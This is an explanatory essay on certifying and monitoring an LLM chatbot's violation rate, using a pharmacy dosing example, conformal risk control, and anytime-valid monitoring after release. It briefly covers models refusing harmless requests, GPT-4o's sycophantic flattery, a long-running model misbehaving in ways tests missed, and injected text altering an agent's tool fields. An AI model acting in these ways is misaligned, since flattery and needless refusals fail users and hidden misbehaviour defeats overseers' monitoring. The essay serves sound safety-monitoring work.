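Suppose the chatbot's raw violation rate is 1 in 1,000, the target is 1 in 10,000, and the pharmacy labels 9,999 outputs. It finds about ten violations and sets the threshold just below the lowest score among them, so the rate of released violations depends on that one score. If no two outputs have the same score, the rate averages 1 in 10,000 over many possible calibration sets. But it exceeds 1 in 10,000 for 37% of those sets, and 3 in 10,000 for 5%.

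For a firmer guarantee, the pharmacy can compute an upper confidence bound on the rate at each threshold and choose the highest threshold whose bound meets the target. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes this option as more conservative and suggests it when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough labels. For the pharmacy, 95% confidence requires about 30,000 labelled outputs instead of 9,999.

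The guarantee also depends on which actions the deployer counts. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps, and says that a target of 1% keeps harmful actions to at most 1% of autonomous actions on average. But its formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including those it withholds. If it withheld 90% of them, as many as 10% of the actions it carried out could be harmful.

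The basic method can't simply target the share of violations among released outputs, because a stricter threshold can increase that share. If the pharmacy releases 1,000 answers with one violation, and a stricter threshold removes 500 clean ones, the share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can miss its target by a wide margin when a stricter setting can increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such cases by relying on the procedure's stability instead of monotonicity.

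With 9,999 calibration outputs, one clean answer that the judge wrongly labels as a violation can also force the threshold below that answer's score. If that score is low, the pharmacy will have to withhold almost every answer.

### How much does a deployer have to withhold?

Suppose the raw violation rate is *m* and the deployer wants a rate of at most *a* among the outputs it releases. If it releases a share *q* of all outputs, at most *a* × *q* of the total can be released violations. At best, everything it withholds is a violation, which accounts for another 1 − *q*. Therefore:

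*m* ≤ *a* × *q* + (1 − *q*), so the share withheld is at least (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this minimum to check whether a target is realistic. For example, a model with 72 billion parameters had a 24% error rate when identifying names in news text. Reducing the rate among released answers to 10% would require withholding at least 15.6% of all answers.

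Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six open models, eight datasets and target error rates of up to 20%. A combination passed if the method could find a confidence-score threshold and show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among released answers met the target. Kotte used three methods of computing the confidence bound. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, and another uses Bernstein's, which, unlike Hoeffding's, takes into account how much the errors vary. The third tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the error rate is below the target, and certifies the threshold if that money grows tenfold.

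The last column of the table applies Kotte's formulas to a much stricter target of 1 in 10,000.

| Bound | Combinations certified | Clean released outputs needed for a target of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 150 million |
| Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 70,000 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 46,000 |

None of the certified combinations exceeded its target error rate on the main test data. Most combinations failed certification because the models made too many errors. On one set of trivia-style questions, 80% of answers were wrong, so meeting a 10% target would have required withholding at least 78% of them. No combination was certified on that set, even with a 20% target. The guarantee also assumes that the test data resemble the calibration data. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

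When violations are rare, the minimum share of answers to withhold is tiny. To cut its violation rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the pharmacy has to withhold at least 99 answers per million. It can withhold that few only if its score ranks every violation above every clean answer. For violations with a yes-or-no definition, Kotte attributes any abstention beyond this minimum to poor ranking.

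Even a few violations that look like ordinary answers can make the target impossible to meet. Suppose 2% of violations get the same range of scores as clean answers. If the pharmacy blocks all the others, the violation rate among released answers is about 2 in a million. Lowering the threshold further removes clean answers and the remaining violations in equal proportion, so the rate stays the same however much the pharmacy withholds. Withholding half the answers would halve the number of violations released per month but leave each released answer as risky as before.

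The scores Kotte tested ranked answers much less accurately than this task requires. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The best score on each dataset had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82. If the scores of bad and good outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, the pharmacy's filter, which catches 95% of violations and blocks 1% of clean outputs, has an AUROC of about 0.998. Under the same assumption, a filter with an AUROC of 0.82 would have to block about 64% of clean outputs to catch 95% of violations.

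A specialised checker can rank outputs better than the model's own confidence. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model's solutions to mathematics problems and set the threshold to allow false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions. A separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the generating model's own token probabilities caught about half. A program that reads doses would probably also work better for the pharmacy than a general confidence score.

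### Separate limits for separate risks

A system can meet an overall limit on violations while one group has a much higher rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fill in fields when they use a tool, such as the amount and account number for a payment. A violation occurs when hidden text in an email or web page changes a field against the user's wishes. Fields that decide where an action goes, such as the account number, made up about 12% of all fields. If all the violations fall in this group, a 1% limit over all fields allows a rate of about 8% within it.

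Their solution is to run conformal risk control separately for each type of field. Each type needs its own calibration set, and with *n* examples the lowest target it can meet is 1 / (*n* + 1). For the fields that specify where an action goes, they had 145 to 531 calibration examples per model, enough for a 1% target. For passwords and similar credentials they had at most 22, so they had to pool this type with other high-risk fields. At a target of 1 in 10,000, a pharmacy that calibrated separately for 20 groups of customers would need about 200,000 labelled answers.

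The method kept violations in the destination fields between 0 and 0.3% for all six models tested, but its usefulness scores were only 9 to 15%. The risk score behind those results used the attacker's text, which a real deployer wouldn't have.

### Handing the question to another model

Instead of refusing, the pharmacy can pass an uncertain question to a more cautious model or a person. Overman and Bayati use conformal risk control to decide when to do this, and say that a few hundred logged examples are enough for calibration. That is plausible for the targets they have in mind, but a target of 1 in 10,000 needs far more examples. Their method also measures risk by the cautious model's own scores, so it can't count that model's mistakes.

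A longer chain might start with a cheap model, which answers if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the question on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide one error budget among the models. Suppose one model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate on those 10 is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate over all 100. At most one model's answer is accepted for each question, so these contributions add up exactly to the chain's error rate, even when the models tend to make the same mistakes. The chain therefore stays within its budget if each model stays within its share.

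Splitting the error target among models requires more calibration data. With three models and a total target of 1 in 10,000, equal shares are 1 in 30,000 each, so each model needs at least 29,999 labelled questions. Sun and colleagues reported their main results at a budget of 45%, with 318 to 384 questions per model. When every model is too unsure, their system gives the user the most confident answer, but they don't count an error even if that answer is wrong. For a hard limit, the pharmacy would have to count errors in these answers too or replace the answers with a fixed refusal.

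A deployer can also build the threshold into generation. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, point out that deleting doubtful claims from a finished answer can leave it incoherent or useless. Their system instead samples from answers that score above a calibrated threshold, and it can also abstain. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, it gave more useful answers than deletion, with the same guarantee. However, in the idealised version of the method, the correction for the unseen output is 1 / (*β* × (*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of calibration prompts and *β* is the probability that the system initially gives to abstention. If *β* is 1%, a target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 999,999 calibration prompts, compared with 9,999 without the factor *β*.

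### Bounding the harm in each case

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes computing an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action and rejecting the action if the bound is too high. It considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true. If nobody knows which, the safest course is to use the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

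Suppose the chatbot is about to tell a customer that she can take the painkiller with a new medicine, and the pharmacy considers three theories about how the two drugs interact.

| Theory | Plausibility, given the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a million |
| B | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 2 |

The method goes through the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a chosen fraction of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those above it. With a fraction of 5%, it keeps A and B, and the bound is 1 in 10,000. This is below the pharmacy's limit of 1 in 5,000, so the pharmacy releases the answer. With a fraction of 0.4%, the method also keeps C, the bound rises to 1 in 2, and the pharmacy withholds the answer. A plain average over the three theories gives about 0.5%, which is also above the limit.

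For the bound to hold with 95% confidence, the fraction must be less than 5% of the plausibility that the true theory had before any data came in. If that plausibility was 10%, the fraction must be below 0.5%, so the pharmacy must take theory C into account. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list. This assumption allows Bengio and colleagues to bound the risk of a single case. Barber and colleagues' results show that methods that assume nothing about the data can't do this.

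Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game with ten possible actions, where the agent dies if its reward exceeds a limit. With a very small fraction, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Deaths were frequent with a large fraction because the safeguard rejected few actions. With intermediate fractions, the safeguard did about as well as the plain average. The researchers list several problems to solve before the method can protect a real system, including limiting overcaution, computing the plausibilities efficiently, and preventing an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates.

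### Are refusals the price of safety?

Making the threshold on a given score stricter never reduces the number of refusals. In *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), raising the threshold of a detector for unsafe requests that combine text and images made it less strict, which reduced false refusals but let more unsafe requests through. The paper uses a threshold of 0.4 but doesn't present it as the best for every use.

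Comparisons between models seem to contradict this. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The paper suggests that models that refuse too much are reacting to alarming words rather than to the purpose of the request.

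Both findings can be true. If all models were equally good at recognising harmful requests, the stricter ones would refuse more and comply less, producing a negative correlation. If they were equally strict but differed in skill, the better ones would do well on both measures, and the correlation would be positive. If they differ in both strictness and skill, the correlation can be near zero. The audit is good evidence that a developer can improve safety without more refusals by building a better detector, but not that tightening an existing threshold would do the same.

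Studies of particular safeguards also suggest that a better detector causes fewer needless refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong protection with almost no refusals of harmless requests, while a competing method often refused more than 10% of them. *SkillShield* (2026) added security rules to the instructions of coding agents and gave the agents 731 ordinary programming tasks. Rules that named specific dangerous commands made the agents refuse 0.11 to 0.14% of tasks on average. Broader principles drawn from past failures caused more refusals, up to 16.3% in one configuration, because harmless tasks can share the features these principles describe. For the pharmacy, a rule against stating a daily dose above 100 mg should therefore cause fewer needless refusals than a general instruction to be careful with medicines.

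## Does the bound still hold after release?

Suppose the pharmacy has chosen a release threshold, and its tests put the rate of illegal doses among released answers below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That bound applies to the chatbot and software that were tested, answering questions like those in the test, with the same judge labelling the answers. Any of these can change after release.

### What can change

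Customers may start asking different things. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. If the pharmacy starts serving care homes, whose residents often take several medicines, it will get more questions about combining medicines and probably more illegal doses.

A few people who keep retrying a prompt can also raise the violation rate. Suppose the chatbot produces one violation per million answers. Then 50 people learn of a prompt that produces a violation 10% of the time, and each of them sends it 100 times. Their 5,000 messages produce about 500 violations. In a month with a million answers, that raises the rate to about 5 in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

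A supplier can change a model's outputs without replacing the model. In August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A similar fault in the pharmacy's chatbot could make "200" a likely token. InfoQ (2025) reported that a separate routing error affected 16% of requests to one Claude model during the worst hour of the error.

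New tools and longer tasks create opportunities for violations that earlier tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

Finally, the judge may change. If a new version wrongly flags 5 acceptable answers in 10,000 instead of 1, the measured violation rate rises by 4 in 10,000 even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The pharmacy can check for this by running both versions of the judge on the same stored answers.

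Many changes in a model's inputs do no harm, so Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue against raising an alarm whenever the inputs look different. They track the error rate and warn only when it has risen by more than a tolerance set in advance. In one test, they ran a network on images of handwritten digits distorted in several ways. Moving the digit within the image looked like the mildest distortion to a human, but it reduced the network's accuracy most.

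### Why an ordinary interval fails when read every day

The pharmacy could label some answers every day, compute a 95% interval for the violation rate from that day's answers alone, and raise an alarm whenever the tolerated rate falls outside it. If the true rate is exactly the tolerated one, up to 5% of these intervals will miss it, causing up to about 18 false alarms a year.

Pooling all the answers since release reduces the number of false alarms, but the chance of at least one is still far more than 5%. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated this chance for doctors who compare two equally good treatments and repeat a 5% significance test as results come in.

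| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Pocock assumed normally distributed results but found a broadly similar pattern for other kinds of results. By these figures, a year of daily checks has a 37 to 53% chance of a false alarm. The estimate fluctuates by chance, and each check may catch it at an extreme. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes the same problem in online experiments, where people watch a dashboard and stop when the result looks significant.

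Pocock's remedy is to make the test at each check stricter. With ten checks, testing at about 1% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. But the number of checks must be fixed in advance, and the pharmacy doesn't know how long its chatbot will run. It could divide the 5% among an endless series of checks, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this gives looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

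### A running test

Suppose the pharmacy tolerates a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 and fears a rise to 5 in 10,000. It keeps a running number that starts at 1. For each labelled output, it multiplies the number by the probability of that result at the feared rate, divided by its probability at the tolerated rate:

violation: 0.0005 / 0.0001 = 5

clean output: 0.9995 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.9996

The pharmacy raises an alarm if the number reaches 20. After 10,000 outputs, it should expect one violation at the tolerated rate and five at the feared rate. Five violations give 5⁵ × 0.9996⁹⁹⁹⁵, or about 57, well above the alarm level. One violation gives about 0.09. About 4,000 clean outputs cancel the effect of one violation, so the timing of the violations matters.

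| Violations | The number reaches 20 if they all occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 560 outputs |
| 3 | 4,600 outputs |
| 4 | 8,600 outputs |
| 5 | 12,600 outputs |

If, before each new question arrives, the chance that its answer will be a violation is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever has happened so far, then the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This is true even if the pharmacy reads the number after every answer for ten years. A bad update or a wave of retries breaks the 1 in 10,000 condition, and then an alarm is correct.

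The proof treats the number as a gambler's money, starting at 1. At the tolerated rate, the average multiplier is 0.0001 × 5 + 0.9999 × (0.9995 / 0.9999) = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower rate, the gambler loses on average. The expected amount of money therefore never exceeds 1. Since money can't be negative, the chance of having 20 or more at any one time fixed in advance is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would put the average above 1.

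That argument, called Markov's inequality, covers only one reading. To cover all of them, we can suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the expected amount is still at most 1. A gambler who ever reaches 20 now keeps at least 20, so the chance of ever reaching it is also at most 1 in 20. This result is Ville's inequality, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) derives its monitor from it in much the same way. In the pharmacy's example, the actual chance of a false alarm is only about 3%, because a violation usually pushes the number well past 20.

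If the rate rises to 5 in 10,000 at release, the alarm comes after about 9,000 answers on average. At a million answers a month, that takes between six and seven hours, provided the pharmacy can label every answer immediately. Detecting a rise from 1 to 5 in a million would take about 100 times as long, or nearly a month.

If the judge had a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 10 of every 10,000 acceptable answers, enough to set off a false alarm quickly. A person should therefore confirm each flagged answer before it counts as a violation.

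### Small rises and late rises

An absence of alarms doesn't prove that the rate is within the limit. In this example, the number tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 2.5 in 10,000, so the chatbot could violate the limit at twice the tolerated rate for years without an alarm. The pharmacy can run a second test alongside the original, with a feared rate of 2 in 10,000, and raise the alarm when the average of the two numbers reaches 20. The average of two fair games is also fair, so the 5% guarantee still holds. Together, the tests would detect a doubled rate after about 100,000 outputs.

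The original test also reacts slowly after a long period at an acceptable violation rate. After 100,000 outputs with ten violations, exactly the rate the pharmacy tolerates, the test's running number is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. If a bad update then raises the rate to 5 in 10,000, the alarm takes about 68,000 more outputs on average, compared with 9,000 if the test had just started.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution in which a new test starts at every output and any test can raise the alarm. For the pharmacy, this amounts to resetting the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee is then weaker, because endless new tests will eventually produce a false alarm. It ensures only that the average number of outputs before a false alarm is at least the alarm level. At a level of 20, false alarms could come every 20 outputs on average, so the level has to be much higher. At a level of one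 million, the average wait is at least a month, and the pharmacy detects a rise to 5 in 10,000 after about 36,000 outputs, or roughly a day.

### What happened when the data changed

Kotte tested what happens when a deployer keeps an old threshold for new data. The 16 tests used thresholds calibrated on news articles or trivia questions. The models then had to identify names in social media posts or Wikipedia articles, or answer questions that people had typed into Google. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released answers, but on the new data the models' raw error rates were 40 to 84%.

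The fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of the 16 tests, and in the worst case the error rate among released answers was 100%. In the other two, they met the target by releasing almost nothing.

Kotte also tested a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer, but it too missed the target in 14 tests, at all seven adjustment speeds tried. The method targets the error rate over all questions asked and counts withheld answers as error-free. So if it releases only a quarter of the answers, an error rate of 10% over all questions means that 40% of the released answers are wrong. The method did help with milder changes, such as moving from the earlier to the later part of one dataset, where fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 tests and adjusted thresholds missed it in one.

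A running monitor never missed the target in the 16 transfers, but only because it withheld every answer. For each possible threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the error rate that stays valid under continuous checking, and it releases an answer only at a threshold whose bound meets the target. Withholding everything was safe when models were wrong about half the time or more, but it left users with nothing. The monitor was more useful when the target was relaxed to an achievable 40%. It then released 56% of one model's answers after the switch from news to social media and kept within the target.

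These error rates are thousands of times higher than the pharmacy's limit. The monitor's bound also does not use the low variance of rare errors. By Kotte's formula, the monitor would need about 500 million error-free labelled outputs before releasing anything at a target of 1 in 10,000. Kotte acknowledges that the monitor withholds too much when risk is low and suggests a bound that adapts to the variance.

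### Outcomes that nobody reports

Kotte's monitor received the right answer to every question, including those whose answers it had withheld. But when the pharmacy's software withholds an answer and sends the question to a pharmacist, nobody checks whether that answer contained an illegal dose, so the pharmacy can't tell whether its threshold is too strict.

The pharmacy may not hear about the released answers either. A customer who takes 200 mg may feel ill without suspecting the chatbot, or may tell a doctor instead of the pharmacy. Suppose one violation in 50 leads to a complaint. A violation rate of 5 in 10,000 then produces one complaint per 100,000 answers. If the pharmacy treated every answer without a complaint as clean, its running number would steadily fall while the chatbot broke the limit five times as often as allowed.

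An alarm needs labels only for released outputs. Kotte proves that the running test remains valid when the system chooses what to release, as long as it chooses before learning whether the output is a violation. It is harder to guarantee that the error rate among released outputs always stays within the target. Kotte proves that if the data can change in any way, a system that learns only about released outputs can't give this guarantee unless it releases nothing, because its first release might be an error.

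The same argument applies to a system that also sees labels for withheld outputs, because its first release might be an error too. Kotte's guarantee for the full-feedback monitor instead covers the average risk of all outputs that pass a given threshold, including those the system withheld while it was still learning. Labels for withheld outputs are still valuable because they let the pharmacy learn how risky a kind of answer is without exposing customers to it.

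The pharmacy can get such labels by having people check a random sample of both released and withheld answers, much as Pinterest samples posts every day. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) also lets the system choose which outputs to label, while keeping a guarantee that holds at all times.

Checking a sample of answers costs less than checking all of them but delays the alarm. If people label 1,000 random released answers a day, they need about nine days to detect a rise in illegal doses to 5 in 10,000 answers. The chatbot gives customers about 150 illegal doses in that time, compared with four or five if every answer were labeled immediately. If the sample's labels arrive a week late, customers receive nearly 120 more illegal doses before the alarm.

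### Deciding in advance what to do

Before release, the pharmacy should write down what will happen when each alarm goes off. Once the chatbot is popular, its managers will have reasons to wait another day or to argue that one of the five violations shouldn't count. Pocock found a similar weakness in cancer research. In a survey of 40 trials, researchers had examined the results of 33 before the end, but 22 of the 38 trials with answers to a question about stopping rules had no such rules.

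Pre-release tests can miss a problem that appears within days of release, as happened to OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, did well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, and released the update anyway. The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

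OpenAI has not published a rate of sycophantic replies for those days or mentioned a numerical limit that triggered the rollback. Flattery is also a matter of degree, unlike an illegal dose. But the company could act within days because it was watching live use and still had the old version. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

For the pharmacy, the right action depends on what the violations have in common.

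| Pattern among the violations | Action |
|---|---|
| Their risk scores are just within the release threshold | Tighten the threshold |
| They share a topic, a customer group or a tool | Send those questions to a pharmacist, or switch off the tool |
| They began with an update, or have no clear pattern | Withdraw the model and restore the previous version |

Tightening the threshold won't help if the violations have the same scores as ordinary answers. The pharmacy can also match its action to the strength of the evidence. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% at an evidence level of 20 and at most 1% at a level of 100, so the pharmacy could tighten the threshold at 20 and withdraw the model at 100.

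These rules should be a minimum. Pocock didn't expect doctors to let a significance test alone decide whether to stop a trial, and the pharmacy's staff should also be free to act sooner. If the chatbot recommends ten times the legal dose, they should suspend the topic after that one answer.

The plan also needs a rule for bringing the chatbot back. OpenAI recreated situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. It then restored limited access. This test is a sensible first step, but it covers only known failures. After a repair, the pharmacy also has to restart its count of clean tests, and it needs about 30,000 new clean outputs for a limit of 1 in 10,000.
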